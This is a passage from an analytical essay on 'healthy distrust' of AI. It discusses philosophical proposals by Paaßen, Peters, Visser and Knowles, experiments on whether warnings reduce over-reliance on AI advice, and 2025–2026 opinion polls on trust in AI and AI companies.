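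| Change of owner | No | No | Minor: UnitedHealth bought the company behind nH Predict | Yes: the main new ground in late 2026 |

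## 2023 to 2025: the proposal to treat some distrust of AI as healthy

The police, the Dutch authorities, the American insurers and Character.AI all gave people reasons for distrust that better software would not have removed. Paaßen and colleagues proposed calling wariness based on such reasons "healthy distrust". Other researchers had already used the term, though not always with the same meaning.

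### Two meanings of one term

In 2023, Peters and Visser used "healthy distrust" to mean a habit of checking. A person with this habit takes "a warranted critical stance towards the AI's outputs" but is still willing to use AI. Their example is a chatbot that writes convincing text and sometimes invents facts. They suggest that designers help users spot doubtful passages, and they warn that a researcher who measured only trust could misjudge the effect of this help. Users might trust the chatbot less because they notice more errors, or trust it more because they can check it, and they might be more watchful in both cases.

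In their survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Visser, Peters and colleagues also argue that some distrust of AI is healthy. They found the phrase "healthy distrust" in older research that treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, where it appears beside "critical trust" and "trust but verify".

Peters later explained that he and Visser wrote "healthy distrust" rather than "appropriate distrust" to remind readers that distrust can have benefits. He also admits that their survey oversimplified its aim of appropriate reliance. Anyone who achieved it perfectly would already know the answers and would use the AI as a mathematician uses a calculator, with no need for trust or distrust. Everyone else has to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Peters thinks this depends on the risk and uncertainty, so the healthy amount of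 distrust may be very small for a creative task and large for medical advice.

For Paaßen and colleagues, by contrast, healthy distrust is a stance towards a usage practice. Suppose that 50 of the insurance company's 1,000 health scores are wrong, and a clerk who compares the scores with the customers' files catches 40 of them. She has healthy distrust in Peters and Visser's sense, and 40 customers get a more accurate premium as a result. But all 1,000 customers still pay according to their predicted health. If one of them objects to that practice, the clerk's checks do not address the objection, and they even help the insurer by making the scores more reliable.

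Peters sees benefits both in distrust during an interaction and in distrust "in using AI", which means asking whether AI suits a task in the first place. He once searched for a synonym for "aligns well", and the search engine's AI summary gave him German translations. The link below it led to an ordinary thesaurus that had what he wanted. He does not pursue this second kind of distrust further, though it is the kind that interests Paaßen and colleagues most.

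### The 2025 definition

Paaßen and colleagues define distrust as a "partially rational and partially affective, careful or negative stance" towards a use of AI in a specific social and technical setting. They also describe it as an intuition that something about this use is not right. They call this distrust "healthy" to indicate that it can be appropriate and desirable.

A stance is an attitude, so a person can have it and still use the system. "Careful or negative" covers a wide range, from a customer who reads the small print to one who campaigns for a ban. Because the stance is only partly rational, it can begin as unease that the person can't yet explain. The setting includes social norms and who has power over whom, so a health score may deserve more distrust in a town with one insurer than in a town with ten, even if every insurer uses the same software in the same way.

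They offer the concept because they think existing ones do not sufficiently account for five observations:

- a system can be trustworthy even though people do not trust it, and perhaps should not
- distrust is a person's stance towards a particular use of a system, and not a property of the system
- distrust involves feelings that theories of rational choice, scepticism and vigilance largely leave out
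- the impulse to assert one's autonomy against automation may justify distrust, even if an institution imposes the automation and one cannot prevent it
- distrust may be the right attitude to have, and perhaps even a virtue

Some of these points were less neglected than the list suggests. D'Cruz had already defined distrust as emotionally charged, and Matthes had argued that it is part of democracy. The observation about autonomy also needs more support, because feeling an impulse does not show that it is justified. A driver may feel the same impulse when a speed limiter slows his car outside a school. The most useful point is that distrust can be directed at a use of AI, since most earlier accounts directed it at a person, an institution or a machine.

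### What a distrustful person has to trust

The definition allows distrust to be healthy but does not specify when it is. To answer that question, Paaßen and colleagues start from the Enlightenment ideal of citizens who accept nothing on authority and ask for reasons. They argue that nobody can fully live up to this ideal in a modern society because specialists produce most knowledge and everyone else has to rely on them.

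The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *On Certainty* that people can doubt anything, but not everything at once. Someone who doubts a map and checks it against the street signs has to take the signs for granted. She can doubt the signs too, but then she needs something else to check them against. Paaßen and colleagues infer from this that anyone who distrusts one thing must trust another, and that to judge whether their distrust is healthy, we have to ask what they trust.

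The paper gives two examples from medicine. A doctor who knows an illness well may distrust an AI system's diagnosis because it does not fit what she has seen in her patients, and she trusts that experience. An experienced computer scientist with no medical knowledge may distrust the result because she notices an artefact in the image, a feature unrelated to the patient's body, and trusts her knowledge of how such systems go wrong.

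The two women learn different things. A system for detecting skin cancer might raise an alarm whenever a photo contains a ruler, because doctors had often laid one next to the dangerous moles in the photos it was trained on. The computer scientist could tell that the alarm is poor evidence, but not whether the mole is dangerous. The doctor might see that the mole is harmless without knowing what set off the alarm.

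Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can base healthy distrust on training, on news reports about racist AI, or on their own experience of discrimination, as long as the distrust has some connection with what the technology does or is meant to do. They do not rank these sources of knowledge, and they disagree with theorists who think that only people who understand a technology's inner workings can criticise it properly. Even someone who reads a program's source code takes things for granted, such as her code editor and her computer's hardware.

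Both medical examples concern wrong outputs, so they fit Peters and Visser's meaning of the term better than the one Paaßen and colleagues propose. But the argument also applies to distrust of a usage practice. The insurance customer trusts her understanding of how the company makes money, and perhaps reports of how it has treated other people. A Medicare patient who distrusts the WISeR reviews trusts a government document about how the reviewing companies earn their fees. Asking what such people trust replaces a vague unease with claims that others can check.

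It does not settle whether the claims are good enough. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease. A doctor who has seen 500 such patients has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen a case. If she hasn't, and the AI system diagnoses that disease, the result will not fit her experience, but this is hardly a reason to distrust it. Or suppose a man refuses a hospital's AI system because he heard in a video that it secretly selects patients for sterilisation. His distrust concerns what the technology supposedly does, and he trusts the video.

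Wittgenstein's point establishes that distrust needs a basis, but not how to distinguish a good basis from a bad one. Paaßen and colleagues write that people need a "trustworthy basis" for their distrust, which presumably rules out the video, but they do not say what makes a basis trustworthy. We have to judge that by ordinary standards of evidence, such as whether the doctor learned how her earlier patients fared or whether anyone else can confirm what the video claims.

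### Who can afford to distrust

People do not have equal access to such a basis. Paaßen and colleagues argue that when an AI system is racially biased, white people can use it without noticing that they are trusting its makers to have trained it properly. Others notice at once because it keeps failing them, and breakdowns that would surprise white users are normal for them.

This can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a system misjudges 1 per cent of people in the majority and 10 per cent of people in a minority. A man from the majority and a woman from the minority each know 20 people from their own group whom the system has judged. The chance that it has misjudged at least one of them is 18 per cent for his acquaintances and 88 per cent for hers. His trust and her distrust may therefore both be sensible responses to what they know, but he would be wrong to dismiss her distrust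 just because he has never seen a mistake himself.

Paaßen and colleagues also list obstacles to finding out more. AI systems are complex, companies keep them secret, and most people lack the time to investigate. The harm often has a single source, but each victim sees only their own case, and only a few researchers and campaign groups put the cases together. For example, a family whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home cannot tell from one refusal whether the insurer treats thousands of others the same way.

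People with good reasons for distrust may still be unable to act on them. An employer can require its staff to follow a system's results, and people who need welfare have to apply the way the authority prescribes. Users of commercial software often have to accept it as it is or go without it. Paaßen and colleagues therefore call healthy distrust a limited option, warn that it can become too heavy a burden, and think that regulation is often necessary as well.

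These limits reduce what distrust can achieve without making it less justified. A welfare applicant can be right to distrust a system she cannot avoid. It would also be unfair to call her distrust less healthy than a programmer's just because she cannot explain how the system works. Paaßen and colleagues avoid this unfairness by accepting the experience of discrimination as a basis for distrust in its own right.

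### Unequal stakes

Two years earlier, in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) described "a healthy distrust of AI" as a check on oppressive uses. They took the word "healthy" from Matthes's defence of distrust in a democracy. Paaßen and colleagues do not cite them, and Peters overlooks them when he calls the 2025 proposal the only AI research to use the term.

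Knowles and colleagues argue that people on the margins of society may reasonably distrust AI that experts have declared trustworthy, because trust depends partly on what a person stands to gain or lose. Someone with money and a stable life can recover if trusting a system turns out to be a mistake, but someone without them may need much better evidence before trusting it.

The risk of error that people should accept can differ greatly, depending on how much an error would harm them. Suppose a benefits office offers to process claims with software, and the faster payment is worth €50 to each claimant. If the software wrongly stops a payment, a claimant with savings loses €100 in time and trouble, while one without savings misses her rent and loses €5,000. The claimant with savings should accept if the chance of a wrongful stop is below 33 per cent, but the other should accept only if it is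 below 1 per cent. If tests put the chance at 5 per cent, the first has reason to accept and the second has reason to refuse, even though they agree about how reliable the software is.

Knowles and colleagues conclude that one person's distrust of a system may be as justified as another's trust in it. The example supports this conclusion about reliance. However, they also describe distrust as an "active stance of opposition" and a moral indictment, and high stakes alone do not justify an indictment. For example, a person may refuse to climb a ladder because a fall would ruin her, without thinking badly of its maker.

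They base the indictment on what institutions use AI for. In 1994, the sociologist Herbert Gans described how other people benefit from regarding the poor as undeserving. For instance, they can blame the poor for social problems that they would otherwise have to solve. Knowles and colleagues argue that AI now helps sort people into the deserving and the undeserving and makes the result look objective, citing the Dutch system SyRI as one example. In their view, experiencing the callousness of the institutions whose work these systems are meant to speed up is enough for someone to distrust such uses, even if they have never encountered a biased AI system.

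That experience is a good reason to start out wary, because an office that treated people harshly when it used paper will probably do the same with software, but it is less clear that the experience is a sufficient reason on its own. The same office could use software to find people who are entitled to help and never asked for it, and Knowles and colleagues themselves suggest that AI should do this sort of thing. People who have suffered from bad administration may also welcome a machine. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) mentions studies in South Africa and Mozambique in which people recognised the risks of AI but were optimistic, partly because they believed it could ease severe problems in local administration.

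Knowles and colleagues call their account speculative and don't claim to know how many people distrust AI for these reasons. Their account is more useful than the 2025 proposal by Paaßen and colleagues for deciding whose distrust should be heard first. But the 2025 proposal covers more cases, because it applies equally to a wealthy customer who belongs to no disadvantaged group and doubts her insurer's motives.

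### Scepticism under another name

Paaßen and colleagues raise some objections to their own proposal. They admit that healthy distrust overlaps substantially with terms such as scepticism and vigilance, though they believe these terms do not fully cover it.

Lange's account of when to defer to AI shows how much the older ideas can explain. He separates reasonable mistrust from a knee-jerk rejection of new technology, or a mere preference for the status quo, without appealing to feelings, power relations or a new concept.

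But his account covers only what to believe, and a Character.AI user who stops confiding in a character because of the new owner may still believe what it says as much as before. Scepticism and vigilance about outputs do little to explain her decision, so a concept of distrust could be useful here.

It may not take a *new* concept, since we could simply say that she distrusts the new owner. That would be enough in many cases, but it fits the WISeR pilot less well. A patient there might think that the agency, the reviewing company and its clinicians are all reasonably honest, and still distrust an arrangement in which the company earns money from refusals. A concept of distrust directed at the usage practice describes her attitude well, and to that extent the reply succeeds.

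### The cost of waiting

If people distrust a useful system, they may lose its benefits. Paaßen and colleagues raise this objection and ask how long an institution must give people to overcome their distrust before it may use a system. They answer that the delay is warranted for many current uses of AI, citing past discrimination, data theft and surveillance, and the hype that keeps producing proposals for questionable new uses. People need time to learn about a proposed use, discuss it and decide.

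Their examples show that some uses of AI do harm, but whether to delay a system for review depends on how likely harm is and how long it would last. Suppose a review takes six months and always detects a harmful system, and a month of harm is as bad as a month of benefit is good. If a harmful system would otherwise run for two years, the review is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 20 per cent. If people would notice the harm and stop the system within three months, the chance would have to exceed 67 per cent.

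The case for delay is therefore much stronger for a secret fraud model, whose victims cannot see their scores, than for a translation app that users can delete. It also depends on who loses by waiting. An insurer that has to postpone its health score mainly loses profit, but if a hospital postpones an accurate screening tool, some patients may die of illnesses that doctors could have caught in time.

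Individuals can miss out in the same way. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies in which older people talked about trusting or distrusting technology. In one of them, several participants at first resisted the mobile phones their children had given them. After some months, a few had learned to keep their schedules on the phones and come to trust them. If these few had distrusted the phones for longer, they would have missed something useful.

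The reply by Paaßen and colleagues succeeds for uses of AI that can cause lasting harm without anyone noticing, but not for AI in general. The objection is also too demanding, because no institution has to wait until everyone feels at ease. If patients distrust a payment rule, the institution can change the rule or show that it does no harm, then proceed even if some patients remain uneasy.

### The word "healthy"

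Calling distrust healthy may praise it without showing that it is justified. If "healthy" means justified, then the claim that healthy distrust is justified is true by definition and doesn't establish whether a particular person's distrust is. Yet readers may get the impression that distrust of AI is generally good for people.

Research on AI almost always treats trust as desirable. Paaßen and colleagues say they chose the phrase "healthy distrust", which pairs a positive word with a negative one, as a striking way to counter this. Their explanation is a fair reply to the complaint that the phrase is rhetorical. "Trustworthy AI" is rhetorical too, and it risks praising a system before anyone has examined how people use it.

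The reply leaves the meaning of "healthy distrust" ambiguous, which affects its own argument. In discussing delay, it counts hesitancy that comes before reasoning as healthy distrust and gives a hypothetical in which people "get over" it. But people should keep justified distrust until the reason for it has gone. The reply's wording makes sense only if "healthy distrust" refers to any unease about AI, justified or not.

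The word "healthy" is also awkward because, by Frevert's account, people had come to treat the ability to trust as a measure of mental health. Calling some distrust healthy keeps that measure but reverses it, which wrongly implies that a person who trusts her insurer after carefully checking its record is less healthy than one who distrusts it. This is a sound objection to the word, but it does little to weaken the idea, because "justified distrust" would mean the same thing and prompt readers to ask what justifies it.

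### Unease and prejudice

Including feelings in the definition is useful because people often sense a problem before they can explain it. One older woman in the studies that Risvy and colleagues reviewed rejected a mobile phone from her family because she was afraid her daughter would use it to check on her constantly. Someone who heard only that she distrusted phones might have offered to teach her to use one, which would not have addressed her fear. Risvy and colleagues interpret such distrust as a way of setting boundaries on what technology may do in one's life.

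Other feelings are less reliable guides. Another woman had her Facebook account hacked and afterwards would not say a password aloud because she thought her smartphone might be listening. In the studies reviewed, good experiences mostly made people trust the same brand or type of device, while bad experiences more easily led them to distrust quite different technologies. This resembles the spillover Karen Jones describes.

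Prejudice can also count as healthy distrust under the conditions that Paaßen and colleagues take from Wittgenstein. Suppose a clinic introduces an AI translator, and some patients feel uneasy about it because more foreigners now come to the waiting room. Their unease meets the conditions because it is about a particular use of AI, is connected with what the system does, and rests on their own experience of longer queues.

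To exclude this case, we need a further condition from Paaßen and colleagues' introduction, that distrust is healthy when relying on a system is in tension with people's autonomy and *justified* interests. The patients have a legitimate interest in short queues, but they are not entitled to shorten them by keeping other people from talking to a doctor. The condition excludes the case only because we already have a view about what the patients may fairly demand. Paaßen and colleagues do not say how to tell a justified interest from an unjustified one.

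Unease is still a reason to look into a practice, though not a reason to condemn it. This fits their view that distrust should give people time to deliberate. The woman who feared her daughter's calls could explain why as soon as someone asked. The uneasy patients could too, and the clinic could then add appointments and keep the translator.

### Context as a kind of design

A designer might object that the contrast between a system and its context is artificial. Someone designed the rule for how Medicare pays the WISeR companies, and can redesign it if it gives patients a reason for distrust. The list of requirements for a trustworthy system could also cover conflicts of interest and what happens to users' data if the company changes owners. Paaßen and colleagues concede that existing lists cover how people use a system as well as how they build it.

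*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* offers a possible reply, although it does not discuss healthy distrust. It argues that no framework can specify the dimensions of context in advance, because people produce the relevant features anew on each occasion. A list of such features for Character.AI in 2024 might well have covered privacy and child safety, but hardly anyone would have thought to include a rule about day-old companies bidding at a bankruptcy auction.

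This shows that no list will ever be complete, but an incomplete list can still remove many reasons for distrust. A flat fee for WISeR reviews would do so whether we called it a change in design or in context. The objection therefore refutes a sharp distinction between design and context.

Still, in practice, different people can make each change. An engineer can correct a biased score, but she cannot decide how the government pays her employer or whether an insurer should price policies by health. A certificate for the software covers only what the certifier examined. The claim that a well-made system can deserve distrust holds as long as "system" means what engineers build and certifiers test.

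### Responses since May 2025

The proposal has had little direct response so far. The University of Paderborn's catalogue lists the paper by Paaßen and colleagues as a preprint, and no detailed criticism from outside their circle seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a response is Peters's dissertation, submitted in September 2025 under the supervision of Ingrid Scharlau, one of the four who made the proposal. He calls their paper closely related to his own work but continues to study how people deal with wrong outputs.

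Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) again use the term in that sense in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*. They argue that the usual measures, which record how much people trust a system and how often they follow it, do not capture healthy distrust. If these measures miss distrust of a system's outputs, distrust of a usage practice will be at least as hard to measure, because a researcher would also need to know what the person thinks the system is for.

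Other works, with different arguments, also support the idea that distrust can be a reasonable response to a use of AI, but they do not test the definition. Amugongo and colleagues argue for mistrust partly on the grounds that AI often places moral demands on vulnerable people instead of committing powerful people to anything. Risvy and colleagues do not want designers to treat all distrust as a fault to remove, and suggest that designers work within the boundaries people set.

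### Does the account give a usable test?

To apply the account to a particular person, we ask which use of AI she distrusts, which of her interests it threatens, whether that interest is justified, and what evidence she has for the threat. This excludes the man with the sterilisation video, because his evidence is inadequate, and the patients who resent the translator, because the interest they want to protect is not justified.

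In harder cases, two people can answer all the questions sensibly and still disagree. For example, the insurance customers at high and low risk of illness may disagree about who should pay for the sick. Paaßen and colleagues would call the high-risk customer's distrust healthy if her interest in sharing costs is justified, but they don't explain how to decide whether it is.

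## 2023 to 2026: experiments and surveys on people's distrust of AI

Paaßen and colleagues argued for healthy distrust but did not test whether it helps anyone. Psychologists have run experiments on the narrower question of whether warning people about an AI system's mistakes helps them avoid those mistakes. Pollsters have asked thousands of people how much they trust AI and the companies that make it.

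### An instruction to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau had 131 people sort 216 pictures on two days. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules about colour, curvature and width that they first had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated fakes. On the first day they worked alone. On the second, each picture came with a suggested answer, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had made up these answers, so they knew which were wrong.

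The AI's advice was right about 90 per cent of the time for the first 72 pictures. Its accuracy fell to 75, 60 and then 45 per cent over the next three blocks of 24 pictures, then returned to 90 per cent for the last 72. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They encouraged one group to use its advice. They told the other group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, and said that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors.

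To compare the groups, they used a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two categories apart. For the photographs and fakes, it depends on the share of real photographs that a person calls real (H) and the share of fakes that she also calls real (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. If she calls 84 per cent of the photographs real but also 50 per cent of the fakes, her d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. If she calls 90 per cent of each real, she gets most of the photographs right, but her d′ is 0 because she isn't telling the photographs from the fakes. For someone who leans towards neither answer, a d′ of 1 means getting about 69 per cent right, and a d′ of 2 about 84 per cent.

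The advice helped, raising average sensitivity (d′) from 0.95 on the first day to 1.83 on the second. Telling people to be sceptical did not help. The group given that instruction gained 0.85 from the advice and the other group gained 0.89, a difference too small to matter. The sceptical group did better in only one of the four versions of the experiment, the laboratory version with shapes, and the difference was in the opposite direction when the same shapes were used online.

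The raw answers in the paper explain why so little changed. Participants accepted 86 per cent of the right advice and 45 per cent of the wrong advice, and 79.3 per cent of their answers were correct. If they had followed all the advice, 79.7 per cent would have been correct. They could often recognise bad advice, but they lost about as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

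The sceptical group accepted wrong advice slightly less often than the other group (44.2 against 46.0 per cent), but also accepted right advice slightly less often (85.1 against 85.9 per cent). Right advice was about four times as common, so per 100 pictures the sceptical group avoided about 0.4 mistakes but made about 0.6 additional ones. These differences may well be due to chance. When a system is right 80 per cent of the time, a warning reduces mistakes overall only if it lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice by more than four times as many percentage points as their acceptance of right advice.

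### Feeling distrust and acting on it

Participants noticed that the advice had got worse, and by the end of the bad stretch they reported less trust and more distrust than before. The paper's abstract states the reverse, but its results section and Peters's dissertation both report that trust fell and distrust rose. The fall in accuracy from 90 to 75 per cent made no clear difference to participants' answers. Their trust and distrust changed only after accuracy had dropped further, and did not return to their starting levels once the advice was good again.

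Participants' behaviour did recover. Their average d′ was about 2.0 before the bad stretch, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. They apparently used the later advice much as they had used the early advice, although they trusted it less. This helped them, since the later advice was just as accurate, but it makes a rating of distrust a poor guide to what a person will do.

People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) and gained less from right advice (−0.26). Distrust may have caused both differences, but people who are good at a task may spot more errors and need less advice, so they could show the same pattern even if their distrust had no effect.

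The instruction had little effect. Peters thinks it unlikely that people missed it, because the laboratory participants both heard and read it, and the online participants had to summarise it in their own words. He suspects that their experience with the advice mattered more than something they had read at the start. He suggests repeating the warning, either at random or just before an error. Warning people just before an error would be more useful, but outside a laboratory it requires some sign that an error is likely, such as a low confidence score.

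The result matters for the disclaimers that companies attach to chatbots. Peters and Scharlau mention a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance, and another in which a single disclaimer shown beforehand did not change what users thought of the chatbot's answers. A notice that people read once may shift responsibility onto them more than it makes them careful.

### Looking for distrust in visual attention

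Questionnaires may miss a vague unease, so Peters and colleagues tried to detect distrust of wrong outputs from what people pay attention to. They expected a wrong label to draw attention, as when a doctor looks longer at a scan because the diagnosis seems odd.

The researchers showed participants two shapes at a time, with a label that supposedly came from an AI and applied to both. The shapes flickered up to a tenth of a second apart, and participants said which had flickered first. People tend to notice a flicker sooner in the shape they are attending to. The researchers used many of these judgements to estimate how participants divided their attention between the two shapes and how many shapes they could process per second.

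When the label was right for one shape and wrong for the other, participants divided their attention equally between the two. Wrong labels may have slowed participants down a little. They processed about 112 shapes per second when the label was right for both shapes and 106 when it was wrong for both, but the plausible range for the difference was −2 to 14, so there may have been no slowdown. People who slowed down more were no better at judging whether the labels were right.

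In both experiments, people attended more to shapes that were easy to classify than to difficult ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They say their measure is of limited use, which seems right. Even if wrong labels had clearly attracted attention, the cause could have been surprise, and it would have taken further tests to distinguish that from distrust. Participants also knew that no real AI had produced the labels.

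The study included a small test of the pausing that Mayo recommends. In a quarter of the trials, participants could ask to see a shape again later instead of judging it at once. Only 12 participants ever did, mostly just a few times, so the researchers could not determine whether pausing helps. Persuading people to pause may be hard when nothing forces them to.

### Errors that people learn from AI

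The wrong advice in these experiments followed no pattern, but many real systems repeat the same kind of mistake, and people can learn it from them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. The supposed AI misclassified every sample with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells and classified all the others correctly.

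Participants could easily have caught this mistake by looking at the picture. In the first experiment, people without the AI misjudged an average of 0.7 out of ten critical samples, while people with the AI misjudged 2.2. In the second, after the researchers switched the AI off, people who had worked with it still misjudged 18 per cent of the critical samples, compared with 5 per cent for those who had never used it. The people who had used the AI also leaned towards its mistake when they judged new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

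Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its wrong advice. In the third experiment, one group began alone and got 7 per cent of the critical samples wrong, but its error rate rose to 37 per cent once the AI's advice appeared. About 81 per cent of all participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Evidently, people can know that a system makes mistakes and still not use that knowledge when a particular piece of advice is wrong.

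Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same task to test whether a warning would help. In the first of three experiments, they told one group that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and told a third nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table gives the share of critical samples that each group misjudged.

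| Group | With the AI's advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI's advice | 4% | 6% |

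The warned groups always made fewer mistakes than the uninformed ones, but the evidence is stronger for some comparisons than for others. In the first experiment, only the "20% wrong" group made reliably fewer mistakes than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, the general warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice, and warned people still did far worse than people who had no AI.

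Vicente and Matute see a benefit from the warnings in the third experiment after they switched off the AI. The unwarned group still made reliably more mistakes than people who had never had advice, and the warned group did not. However, the most important comparison is between the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ reliably. The third experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, though its result points in the same direction as the other two. The warnings also had no clear effect on how people judged the new, ambiguous samples.

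### Why the results differ

Warnings worked in Vicente and Matute's study in Spain but not in Peters and Scharlau's in Germany, though the two studies made different comparisons. Vicente and Matute compared people who received a warning with people who heard nothing about errors. Peters and Scharlau told *both* of their groups that the AI could make errors, then tested whether also instructing people to be cautious made a difference. It may help to tell people about possible errors, even if the extra instruction does not.

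The difficulty of the task probably mattered even more. People could diagnose the tissue samples almost perfectly on their own, so they lost nothing if a warning made them ignore the AI. The German participants needed the AI's help. A reminder to look carefully at the picture helps people who can check the AI's answer that way, but it does little for someone who can't tell whether a face is real.

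The AI's mistakes also differed between the studies. In the tissue task, it failed on one recognisable type of sample, so a careful person could learn when to ignore it. In the German experiments, the wrong advice came at random, so people could judge it only by their own view of each picture.

Finally, Vicente and Matute mainly counted mistakes on samples for which the advice was wrong. Anything that makes people less willing to follow advice appears helpful by that measure. They checked the other samples in their first experiment and found no harm, but the task was easy, so harm was unlikely. Peters and Scharlau counted all answers, so they also recorded when people rejected good advice.

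The findings are therefore compatible. A warning is most likely to help when people can check the advice themselves and the system's errors follow a pattern. Even then, it may reduce trust that is warranted. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### How many people distrust AI

In a February 2026 opinion poll, 58 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI not much or not at all, while 35 per cent said they had at least a fair amount of trust in it (YouGov, 2026).

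The American figure of 58 per cent probably includes many people who are neutral about AI rather than distrustful, because people who know little about something may also say they don't trust it much. In a 2025 survey of British adults about information and recommendations from AI, YouGov included a neutral answer. Of those surveyed, 28 per cent trusted AI at least somewhat, 26 per cent were neutral and 42 per cent expressed distrust, including 22 per cent who did not trust it at all. Without the neutral answer, some of the 26 per cent would presumably have expressed distrust.

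The answers also depend on what people are asked to trust AI to do. In a poll of 1,099 Americans that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 64 per cent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions and 56 per cent had little or no trust in it to make unbiased ones. In Britain, YouGov found trust especially low where AI acts on its own. These answers come closer to opinions about a use of AI than answers to a single question about "AI" do, but people still had to imagine who would be making the decisions and about whom.

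Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected a positive one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

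Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. The experts may be right about what the technology can do, but patients might be thinking of uses that would work well and still leave them worse off, such as a tool that helps insurers refuse claims. It is unclear from the percentages whether this explains any of the gap.

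### Using AI without trusting it

Many people use AI but have little trust in it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center (2026). The same survey found that few people are hopeful about AI's effect on society.

In YouGov's February poll, 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent had little or no trust in it. These add up to 121 per cent, so at least 21 per cent must belong to both groups, and the true share could be as high as 58 per cent. Only 23 per cent used AI regularly, and they may be the more trusting users.

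People who use AI but distrust it are not necessarily inconsistent. Someone may ask a chatbot for a recipe, where a mistake would do little harm, and have no trust in AI that judges job applications. She may check what the chatbot tells her, or have little choice about using it because her employer expects her to. In 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would say to the leaders of large AI companies. Many found AI useful for everyday work but worried about trust, control and misuse. The sample was not representative, since participants had agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, and those who distrust AI most had probably declined.

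Usage figures are therefore as weak a sign of trust in AI as health insurance sales are of trust in insurers. Widespread distrust in a poll also does not mean that people will stop using AI. The participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiment kept using the advice too.

### Distrust of the companies and their regulators

Pew also found that 59 per cent of Americans distrusted companies and 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). But the article's headline says two-thirds "don't trust" the government on this, so the figures may again include people who merely lack trust.

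The second figure gives reason to doubt that regulation will reassure people. Sztompka's paradox is that building distrust into institutions allows people to trust more, but this happens only if people believe that the institutions do their job. If an insurance customer distrusts both her insurer and its regulator, the regulator's approval of the health score gives her no reason to feel safer.

Surveys have also found distrust of AI companies outside America. In October 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrusted both the technology and the executives who promote it. These findings fit the philosophers' view that people who say they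 distrust AI may partly mean the people behind it.

Some of this distrust follows party lines. In the annual Axios Harris ranking of company reputations, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap widened after the presidency changed hands, which suggests that many people judge the company partly by its political associations. This can be reasonable, since a company's ties to a government can affect how it behaves and who holds it to account. But a voter who came to distrust the company only because her party did would have no good reason for that distrust.

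### Differences between countries

Distrust of AI varies greatly around the world. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who trust AI minus the share who distrust it. Net trust averages about +50 percentage points in Africa, South America and Asia. Morning Consult says distrust is concentrated almost entirely in the rich English-speaking countries.

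The cooling that Gallup found in the United States is not a worldwide trend. Stanford HAI (2026) describes a yearly survey in which 59 per cent of people across the countries covered thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55 per cent in 2024. Stanford HAI also compared countries by trust in AI and by how many workers deliberately use it in their jobs. India and Nigeria ranked highest on both measures, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were comparatively low.

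High trust in Nigeria could have several causes. Like people in the studies from South Africa and Mozambique, Nigerians may hope that AI will improve on badly run public services. They may also have had fewer encounters with AI that makes decisions about them, as opposed to AI they use themselves. Who answers the surveys may also matter, because people without internet access rarely take part in online polls.

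It is also hard to tell from these figures what people mean by trust. A Nigerian who trusts AI may expect accurate answers from it, while a German who distrusts it may be thinking of what companies do with her data. They could agree about both accuracy and data use and still give opposite answers. A country's score is therefore not evidence of how well informed its people are or how good their experiences with AI have been.

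### Whether the distrust is well founded

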